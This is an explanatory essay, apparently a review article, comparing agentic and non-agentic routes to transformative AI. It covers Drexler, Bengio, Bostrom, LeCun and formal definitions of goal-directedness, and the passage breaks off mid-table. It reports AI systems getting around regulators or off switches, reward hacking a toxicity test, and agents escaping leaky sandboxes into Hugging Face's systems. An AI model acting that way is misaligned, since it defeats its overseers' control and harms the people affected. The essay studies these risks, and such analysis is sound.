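# Comprehensive AI and agentic AI: do transformative tasks need autonomous, goal-directed systems?

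## The question and the three answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some things better than any person can, and AI safety researchers have argued for decades about what happens when they also surpass people at work such as scientific research. The researchers ask whether people could use such systems safely, and whether the most valuable work needs an *agent*, meaning a system best understood as choosing actions to bring about some outcome, or whether a system without goals would do as well. Their answers fall into three groups. Some people think AI will never be strong enough for the question to matter. Others expect a superintelligent agent to pursue its own goals at humanity's expense. A third group thinks people can have the capability without building an agent.

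Suppose a research hospital asks an AI system to find a cure for a disease. If the system only answers questions, it returns a list of likely mechanisms, a probability for each, and the experiments that would best tell them apart. The staff reject any experiments that look unethical or too expensive, run the rest over some months, enter the results and ask again. If the system instead has a budget, laboratory robots, an email account and permission to do whatever the project needs, it orders the reagents, runs the experiments, revises its plan the night the results arrive, pays a contractor to recruit patients, and continues until there is a cure.

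The project-running system's advantage over the question-answering one is that it never waits for a person; it need not know any more biology. The size of this advantage depends on how often people would otherwise step in. In *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) observes that a daily check might barely slow a system, while human approval of every internal decision could make it very slow. This independence is also the source of the danger. A system that selects its actions for their effect on the outcome has a reason to get around anything that might prevent the cure, which could include a regulator, a budget cut or an off switch, even if nobody built in any malice. The question-answering system does nothing between questions, though it can be wrong and its owners can use it to design a weapon.

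The difference between a question-answerer and an agent is smaller than it looks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that anyone can turn a question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, doing it, and feeding back what happened. The hospital staff were running a slow version of that loop, but it wasn't an agent's loop because they could refuse a step, and sometimes did.

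### Learning to predict and learning from reward

Both of these imaginary systems would contain a trained model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Developers choose a score, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve it. When training ends, the developers can freeze the numbers, so that each released version is what Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls a fixed and stable piece of software. It can compute outputs from inputs without learning anything further.

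The score can measure prediction. The training program gives the model a text with the end cut off and checks what probability the model assigned to the word that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.22 if the model gave the right word a probability of 80 per cent, and about 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent. The right word was already in the data before the model ran, so the model's output cannot change it.

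In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's outputs are actions that affect an environment, which might be a game, a simulated laboratory or a computer with a web browser. The environment returns a reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high reward. In the standard form that Bengio and colleagues describe, the aim is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. A model can therefore learn to give something up early to gain more later, including in ways its designers never thought of. If developers reward a drug-design model for every compound that passes a toxicity test, it may learn to propose safe compounds or compounds whose toxicity the test misses, because both earn the same reward.

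Whether a system is trained by prediction or by reward affects how likely it is to pursue outcomes, but doesn't settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues argue that prediction doesn't always produce harmless tools, because a model that learns to predict human text learns to imitate people, who deceive one another and want to go on living. According to Drexler, training with reward need not produce an agent, since reward shapes a system during training but the finished system uses its skills without receiving any. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he called reinforcement learning a technique for developing systems that provide services, though he added that a money-maximising learner loose on the internet with no checks could turn nasty. Developers use both methods on general-purpose models, training them to continue text and to give answers that human raters like.

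### "Superintelligent-level" and "transformative"

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, uses a similar standard. Carlsmith (2025), in the first essay of *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, counts an AI as superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where there is room to be better. (Noughts and crosses doesn't count.)

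These are definitions of a single thing that can do everything, and Drexler objects to starting there. He thinks they also conflate two meanings of "intelligent". We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for being good at the job. The two are hard to separate in people, but developers routinely separate them in software. He therefore speaks of *superintelligent-level* capability, which is performance well above the best humans at a task, by any kind of system. A pocket calculator has it for arithmetic, and the program AlphaZero has it for the board game Go. A translation system would work better with superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and outputs another. A single system that met Carlsmith's standard would have superintelligent-level capability at nearly every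 task, but a thousand separate systems might together have the same capability even if none of them came close to meeting that standard.

A *transformative* task is one whose automation would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Arithmetic alone doesn't qualify, and curing one disease probably doesn't either, but automating the research that leads to cures would. Transformative work may not require superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that experiments and construction take time however clever the planner is. Where these take up most of the time, fast systems only slightly better than people might achieve roughly as much as a full superintelligence.

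### What the three camps claim

The strongest version of the sceptical answer is that machines win at chess and will take over a good deal of office work, but more progress of the same kind will not lead to a machine capable of original science. On this view, that would take breakthroughs of an unknown kind, and nobody can predict when they will come. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, cite the AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for versions of this claim. Their claim concerns current methods and the near term. It is much weaker than what a sceptic needs in order to dismiss the question altogether, which is that such a machine will never be built, or something close to that.

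The main proponents of the own-goals answer are Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, breaks the case into theses. A superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on earth under its control. Its abilities would not determine its final goals. By *instrumental convergence*, very different final goals would give it reasons to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky adds an argument that would also apply to the hospital's question-answerer. In a passage that Grace reproduces, he argues that a system able to pick a brilliant answer out of all possible answers must already be a powerful optimiser, and so needs goals merely to decide how to think. On that view, answering questions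 only seems separable from wanting things because in people the wanting goes on in the background. The underlying worry dates back at least to around 1951, when Alan Turing, quoted in Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), expected machines to take control.

The main proponents of the non-agentic answer are Drexler, Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell) and Yoshua Bengio. Drexler argues that people want results from AI, such as a translation, an aircraft part or a diagnosis. Producing each is a bounded task that needs limited time and resources, and a system that spent effort protecting itself or gathering power would do it worse. In his view, if developers build enough such services, including the service of developing new ones, people will have everything a superintelligent agent was supposed to provide and will still make the choices themselves.

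The sceptics and the own-goals camp disagree about whether any machine will become capable enough to overpower people who want to switch it off. A sceptic could therefore accept everything Bostrom says about goals without being worried.

The sceptics and the non-agentic camp disagree about whether task-by-task automation will stall before it reaches research. Drexler names Chollet and the writer Kevin Kelly as sceptics, and suspects that many doubters are really objecting to the idea of a self-improving agent, which is habitually tied to rapid progress. He argues that if any given set of human tasks can be automated, then so can the tasks that make up AI research. The argument depends mostly on that premise, which a sceptic will deny.

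The own-goals camp and the non-agentic camp are less opposed than they sound. One can believe that a superintelligent agent would pursue its own goals without believing that anyone needs an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic alternative because they take the danger of agents seriously. Drexler grants much of the danger too. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) on the blog Slate Star Codex, he assumes that somebody will eventually build a self-improving agent, agrees that this could go very badly, and hopes that AI services will by then be good enough to help contain it. The two camps disagree about a further premise, that superintelligent-level performance on large tasks requires the pursuit of outcomes, or at least leads to it in practice. The dispute is partly conceptual (does a strong enough search for an answer amount to having a goal?) and partly about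 what training produces. Karnofsky (2012), in the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, complained that his opponents assumed the premise instead of arguing for it. He had some grounds for this, since one paper that people kept recommending to him defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

One can also accept that non-agentic systems would suffice for transformative tasks but doubt that people will settle for them. Carlsmith lists non-agentic AI among the ways to get the benefits of superintelligence without having to control superintelligent agents. He still devotes his series to the problem of controlling them, because he thinks people may well build them quite soon.

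### From tool AI to Scientist AI

The non-agentic answer is fairly recent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the phrase "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2012, Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, which was then working towards a "Friendly" AI agent, and proposed AI that displays its recommendations and leaves people to act on them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared such tools with three other types of system. Drexler circulated his documents on AI services from 2016 and published them together in 2019. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals.

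Bostrom's four types still supply much of the vocabulary. An *oracle* only answers questions, and his example of a narrow one is the calculator. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A commenter on Grace's notes offers the industrial robot as an example. A *sovereign* acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range, and the same commenter suggests automated trading systems. A *tool* is software that isn't goal-directed at all. Karnofsky's standard example is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best, which the driver can ignore. In the hospital example, an oracle would name a promising compound, a genie would synthesise twenty compounds on request and stop, a sovereign would try to eliminate the disease worldwide, and a tool would display a ranked table.

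Oracles and tools are easy to confuse. "Oracle" describes how a system can affect the world, while "tool" describes how it works internally, so Bostrom's oracle may be a tool or an agent whose only possible action is to answer questions. Drexler uses "oracle" more narrowly, for question-answering systems that are not agents. The broader sense is safer to use because it leaves open the disputed question of whether such a system is an agent.

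Grace suggests that two scales underlie the four types: how goal-directed a system is, and how much say people have in what it does as it runs. She thinks one broadly substitutes for the other, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it has to direct itself. But she allows for exceptions, such as a program that reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books all day, without supervision and without aiming at any outcome. The possibility of such a program means that autonomy (how much a system does without human approval) and goal-directedness are different properties.

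Bostrom did not rank the types from safe to dangerous. Each could more or less emulate the others. A sovereign can answer questions, and the owner of an oracle can ask it for the blueprints of a sovereign. An obedient oracle also gives a great deal of power to whoever asks the questions. In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that giving a system an explicitly agent-like structure can make it more predictable and transparent, which is nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's intuition.

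### A rival way of dividing the field

Amadori and colleagues also sort expert opinion about advanced AI into three doctrines, but these only partly match the three answers here. Their *extinction* doctrine, on which humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out, fits the own-goals answer well. Their *dominance* doctrine holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. It doesn't match the non-agentic answer, though both suppose that people stay in charge, because it requires operators to keep control of whatever they build, agent or not. Amadori and colleagues identify this optimism about control as what distinguishes the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine.

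None of the three doctrines corresponds to capability without agency. The paper classifies people by the consequences they expect, so a proposal to build a different kind of system doesn't fit naturally into its categories. The paper cites Bengio among its sources for the extinction doctrine, which accurately reflects his fears but omits his proposed remedy.

The remaining category, the *replacement* doctrine, covers people who expect AI to take over human tasks without upending the economic and geopolitical order. It includes LeCun, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose essays describe AI automating most jobs and speeding up science while nation states and markets carry on. Altman and Amodei both expect AI to become very powerful and predict dramatic progress within a few years, so the question about agents still applies to their view, as it would not if they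 expected the technology to stall.

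## The view that AI will never be strong enough

People who doubt that AI will ever be strong enough to worry about usually combine three claims. The first is that no machine will outperform people in every area. The second is that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind today's chatbots, will not lead to such a machine. The third is that superhuman skill would not give a machine much power over the world. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. Chatbots could keep reasoning badly without limiting what other machines can do, and hospitals could take decades to adopt software that already outperforms their doctors.

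Yann LeCun, probably the best-known sceptic, holds some of these views and rejects others. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. According to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge some day, though not within three years, but he denies that LLMs will lead to it.

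### Are people already close to the limit?

Machines beat everyone at chess, but Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI would surpass those people. They point out that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools, and they regard AI as another such tool.

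Put that way, the claim risks being true by definition, because someone who has the AI can always copy its answer, so the pair need never do worse than the machine alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the AI. They need the empirical premise that few real tasks resemble chess, and they offer two reasons for it. First, superhuman speed matters in only a few jobs, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, and people can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts of those jobs. Second, in many other tasks, much of the error comes from randomness in the world, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

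Suppose a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning an election. Under the logarithmic penalty described earlier, a forecaster who says 60 per cent has an average penalty of 0.673 over many such elections, and one who says 70 per cent averages 0.696. A superintelligence could not get below 0.673 without better information, and a decent human forecaster is already close. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

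The limit is real, but the claim that people are already near it still needs evidence. The prediction about persuasion is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people give to charity anyway. By that standard, an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not count as evidence against the prediction. A stronger test would try to persuade people to do themselves serious harm, but no ethics board would approve it.

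The argument also barely applies to scientific research, the work that matters most here. Mathematical proofs lack the randomness that may affect elections, and there is no obvious reason to think that human mathematicians are close to the best possible.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun's objection is to LLMs specifically. In Shaastra's interview *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he described an LLM as a system that turns an input into an output with a fixed amount of computation. A system that spends the same computation on easy and hard questions cannot stop and think about the hard ones. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* reports that, while at Meta, he also said LLMs do not understand the physical world, have no persistent memory, cannot really reason, and cannot break a plan into smaller plans.

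LeCun's alternative is a *world model*. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses a scene into an internal description and predicts how that description will change. Given a video of a glass sliding off a table, a program that tries to predict every pixel of the next frame will waste most of its computation on reflections and shadows. JEPA can learn that the glass will fall without learning where each glint of light will be. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to build such models.

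The point about fixed computation is weaker than it used to be. An LLM uses a fixed amount of computation on each word, but developers now train models to write out long chains of intermediate steps, so a hard problem can get thousands of times more computation than an easy one. The point about the physical world has held up better. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports a study of 29 October in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This is relevant evidence for LeCun's view, but he has a company that depends on the result, and a better internal picture is not yet better performance at research.

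He expressed a weaker version of that view in June 2026, when, according to Observer, he said that improving language models could be one path forward, but "kind of a slow way". By September he was saying that they were not a viable path at all. The weaker version is much easier to defend, but it gives people far less reason to stop worrying.

LeCun's own proposal is another reason not to take comfort from his view. He says a world model would predict the consequences of possible actions and choose the best ones, which is close to the definition of an agent. If he is right, reaching human-level AI will require systems that are *more* agent-like than a chatbot. Alliancy ends on a similar point, that the models LeCun wants to build seem to be the ones to worry about.

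### Benchmark results and forecasts

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the sceptic François Chollet co-founded, released a test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

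The foundation got that figure with its standard scaffold, the code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to the game. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different scaffold, which used OpenAI's methods for managing the information available to the model. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. But the 37-point gap is relevant to LeCun's argument. He may be right that an LLM lacks a proper memory, but developers can supply some of what it lacks with ordinary software, so a system that contains an LLM may not have all of the LLM's limits.

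In mathematics the rise was about as steep. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems where the original had 50, and the revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But errors cannot explain most of the gain. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent.

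These results are strong evidence against the idea that present methods were about to stall on unfamiliar problems. They also weaken the case for a human ceiling, at least in mathematics. They don't address LeCun's point about the physical world, since neither benchmark involves interacting with the real world.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates the growth of effective computation by multiplying three yearly trends: 1.5 times more computation per dollar, 2.5 times more spending on hardware, and 3 times more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold growth a year. Three more years at that rate would multiply effective computation by a thousand. The report acknowledges that nobody knows how much more capable this would make AI, and that current methods may reach their natural limits by the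 end of the decade.

A plateau would be less reassuring than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall to about a quarter of its level each year even if spending on hardware stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so anyone with a modest budget could afford what only the largest companies can afford now.

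Expert forecasts differ widely. Some people in what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance camp expect superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The institute ran the survey in April and May, before Astra's results. Even so, the median expert on that panel doubts such AI will arrive within the next decade but expects it this century.

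Such forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question measured parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably object that passing exams is a poor guide to whether a machine can do a professional's job.

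### What a high score leaves out

Their objection applies to benchmarks generally. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, whereas the harder part of a lawyer's work is judgement, such as deciding how to argue a case when reasonable colleagues disagree. An examiner can mark knowledge of the law automatically. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the parts of a job where success is easy to check, which are also the parts where AI is strongest.

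A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, describes an agent that is 70 per cent accurate. If it always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, a firm can give it only those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, it is nearly useless without supervision. His team measured agents' reliability, which includes this consistency and whether they cope with small changes, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can undo. Over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

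Narayanan also doubts AI's creativity. Training can reward a faster algorithm because a computer can time it, but nobody knows how to score a surprising connection between distant fields. He thinks LLMs are nowhere close to the great "Eureka" moments of science, though he allows for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Those exceptions are becoming harder to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. But results are easier to check in mathematics than in other sciences, so Narayanan could still be right about biology even if he is wrong about number theory.

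### From skill to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument survives all of this because it does not require AI to stay weak. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they say safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The usual fear is that growing capability brings growing power and ends in loss of control. They think people can keep power from growing with capability.

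One reason is that new technology spreads slowly. Somebody has to turn a new method into products, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around them. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came some forty years later, after they had redesigned the whole factory around the production line. Where mistakes can do serious harm, the delay also protects people. The health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly repeated what doctors already knew.

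Carlsmith expects even a superintelligence to face delays. Clinical trials are one example, and Narayanan notes that they can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously but agree that it would not be omnipotent and might never cure ageing. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on general AI tend to treat it as a magic solvent for human institutions.

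A reply on LessWrong, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the central inference does not follow, because impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. That seems right, since a sufficiently capable AI could help redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not. Narayanan himself now says that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that build their own improved successors. He doubts, though, that any single laboratory achievement would have sudden effects outside the laboratory.

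Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a more damaging concession about attacks. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not their reassurance about safety, and they reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the two arguments were always separate. Slow adoption protects jobs, but it does not protect people from attackers, who can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Against misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on society's defences keeping up. The original essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission from an argument about power.

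In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the agents did as they were asked and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. Even if he is right and better engineering would have prevented the break-in, the agents affected the systems of a company that had not adopted them, and they did so without being superhuman at everything. One break-in is far from power over the world, but it did not depend on businesses first reorganizing their work around AI.

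The claim about power is therefore strong for medicine and most of the economy, and weak for computer intrusion. It would matter even more if machines did surpass people at everything, because limits on what they could do with their skill would be the only protection left. Many of those limits are choices, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. They describe letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end as "an ever-present temptation". Regulators, trials and access controls slow down anyone who has to go through them. A very capable system might accept such limits or look for a way round them, depending on whether it is pursuing an outcome of its own.

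## What makes a system an agent

It can be hard to tell whether a system is pursuing an outcome of its own, and the several meanings of "agent" add to the confusion. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software never agrees to anything. Companies that sell "AI agents" use the word in close to the legal sense, for software that carries out a job for its owner. Safety researchers who worry about agents mean nearly the opposite, a system that might obstruct its owner because it is trying to achieve some outcome.

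### Five things "agentic" can mean

People call a system "agentic" for at least five reasons. It may act without waiting for approval, use tools such as a web browser, plan several steps ahead, persist from one task to the next, or choose actions for their effect on outcomes beyond its task. Recent products often combine several of these properties, but each can occur without the other four.

A car's airbag has to act without approval to be useful, but it has no plan or memory. A chat model that looks up an exchange rate with the user's permission and reports it has used a tool but done nothing else on the list. A route planner works out a sequence of forty turns but leaves the driver to make them. A spelling checker that stores the words its owner adds persists through years of documents, but it only underlines words. One of the older definitions collected in *A Systematic Approach to Artificial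 Agents* (2009) distinguishes agents from ordinary subroutines by their persistence, and by that standard alone the spelling checker would be an agent.

Caring about outcomes beyond the task is the hardest of the five to find in isolation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, discuss the worry that a system rewarded for clicks will push its users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably, even though its task is only to find them something to read. Training could leave a system with a slant towards articles that change people's minds even if a human editor approves every recommendation and the system has no tools, makes no explicit plan and forgets each session when it ends. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal requires some persistent state to keep track of it, but a trained model's fixed parameters can serve as that state,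 so a system can have a lasting goal without remembering earlier sessions.

Autonomy is the first of these properties. Goal-directedness, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour as needed to bring about a given outcome, is closest to the last, but it can be limited to the task. A chess engine, for example, searches extensively for winning moves but does nothing to prevent anyone from unplugging it.

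### Definitions that list ingredients

Drexler is inclined to call a system an agent if it is "best thought of as directed toward goals", does some kind of planning, and interacts with the world. He said this when an audience member asked at what point more general AI services become agents, and he added that many useful services already are. His first example was the self-driving car, which has to make decisions and plan, but has a bounded task because it drives to the station and stops. He contrasted it with a translator that has vast knowledge of the world but is still only a function from text to text. On this test, then, neither knowledge nor independence is what makes a system an agent. A car that asked its passenger to confirm every turn would still be planning its way to a destination.

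Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome in the environment over another when all else is equal. A chess program favours winning over losing, but a model trained only to predict human text has no such preference because its probabilities follow the data.

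A system needs very little to count as having a preference in this sense. If the designers of a program that detects tumours in scans give tumours twice the weight of healthy scans in training, Bengio and colleagues would say the program prefers one answer, because the data did not dictate that weighting. Where an unweighted program would report a 40 per cent chance of a tumour, this one would report about 57 per cent. That preference alone is no reason to fear the program. Bengio and colleagues can agree, because they claim that a system needs all three pillars to be dangerous, and that removing any one prevents most ways of losing control.

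Bengio and colleagues also agree with Drexler that a self-driving car is an agent and that people can probably live with it, but for a different reason. Drexler accepts the car because its task is bounded, while they accept it because its knowledge is narrow. If a manufacturer gave the car all the translator's knowledge of the world, Drexler could still accept it as long as its job ended at the station, but Bengio and colleagues would lose their main reason for calling it safe.

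### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

A list of ingredients does not explain how to detect a goal. Much of the technical work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system both as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which optimises some function. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description given the system's behaviour.

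Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, and lets the mouse discover this over many trials, a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to choosing left.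 It will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. A clockwork mouse that always runs right will keep running right in both cases, even though it did just as well as the real mouse in the original maze.

Oddly, a thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally isn't an agent once it is frozen.

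That fits Drexler's point that reward shapes a system during training and is absent afterwards. But a frozen policy can still carry out a long series of actions that training selected for their results, so his point is less reassuring than it sounds. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often also examine the process that created the system.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

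*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical score for goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. The researcher first picks an outcome that the system might be pursuing. The method then constructs a range of hypothetical systems that pursue it, from hopeless to perfect, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. It finds the one that best predicts the real system's actions and measures how much better it predicts them than random guessing does. For each decision, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the hypothetical system gave to the action taken, minus the natural logarithm of that action's probability under random guessing. The total score is the sum over all decisions, averaged over how the real system behaves.

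Their mouse makes a single choice between moving towards the cheese and moving away, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting pursuer also does so 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The figure for a coin toss is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always fled the cheese would also score 0.69, because avoiding an outcome counts the same as seeking it.

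The score measures evidence of trying, so it also depends on how hard the task is. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. A perfect player's score, measured against that target, fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more ways of moving would have reached it anyway.

A graded measure suits a property that comes in degrees. It also avoids a problem with Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, which requires the modeller to say in advance which variables describe how the world works and which describe what happens in it. MacDermott and colleagues show that essentially the same mouse is classified as an agent or not depending on how those variables are labelled.

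But their own method depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way can get a perfect score for pursuing its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it writes is of little use. If a system has a goal that nobody thought to test for, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also covers only the situations in which the researchers observed the system, a serious limitation if the fear is that a model will behave differently once it has more power.

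Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples don't seem damaging. For instance, when a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering looks the same as the best possible search for cheese. The measure gives the mouse a zero, which seems right when its behaviour provides no evidence either way.

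They have a stronger argument about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and watching it in one maze can't tell us which. Similarly, a model that helps its users may be pursuing helpfulness or high ratings, and the two look alike until an unhelpful answer would get the better rating. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just bad at smelling, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. These arguments show that a score always depends on a model of the goal and the surroundings, but not that all such models are equally good.

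### Seven systems under four definitions

Drexler gave the verdicts on the translator and the car. Bengio and colleagues discuss chess programs, autonomous driving and language models with and without a scaffold, and Kenton and colleagues discuss a firm that sets prices. The other entries below apply the definitions to cases their inventors did not discuss.

| System | Goals, planning and interaction | Three pillars | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Prediction score |
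|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator with vast world knowledge | No | Very intelligent, few affordances, no goal if trained only to predict | No, once frozen | High for accuracy, low for how its readers vote |
| Route planner | No, since the driver does the acting | Prefers quick routes, almost no affordances | Depends on whether a road closure counts as an input or as a change in how the world works | High for short journeys, if drivers obey it |
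| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes, in a narrow field | Not if someone reverses the steering and the software can't relearn | High for reaching the destination |
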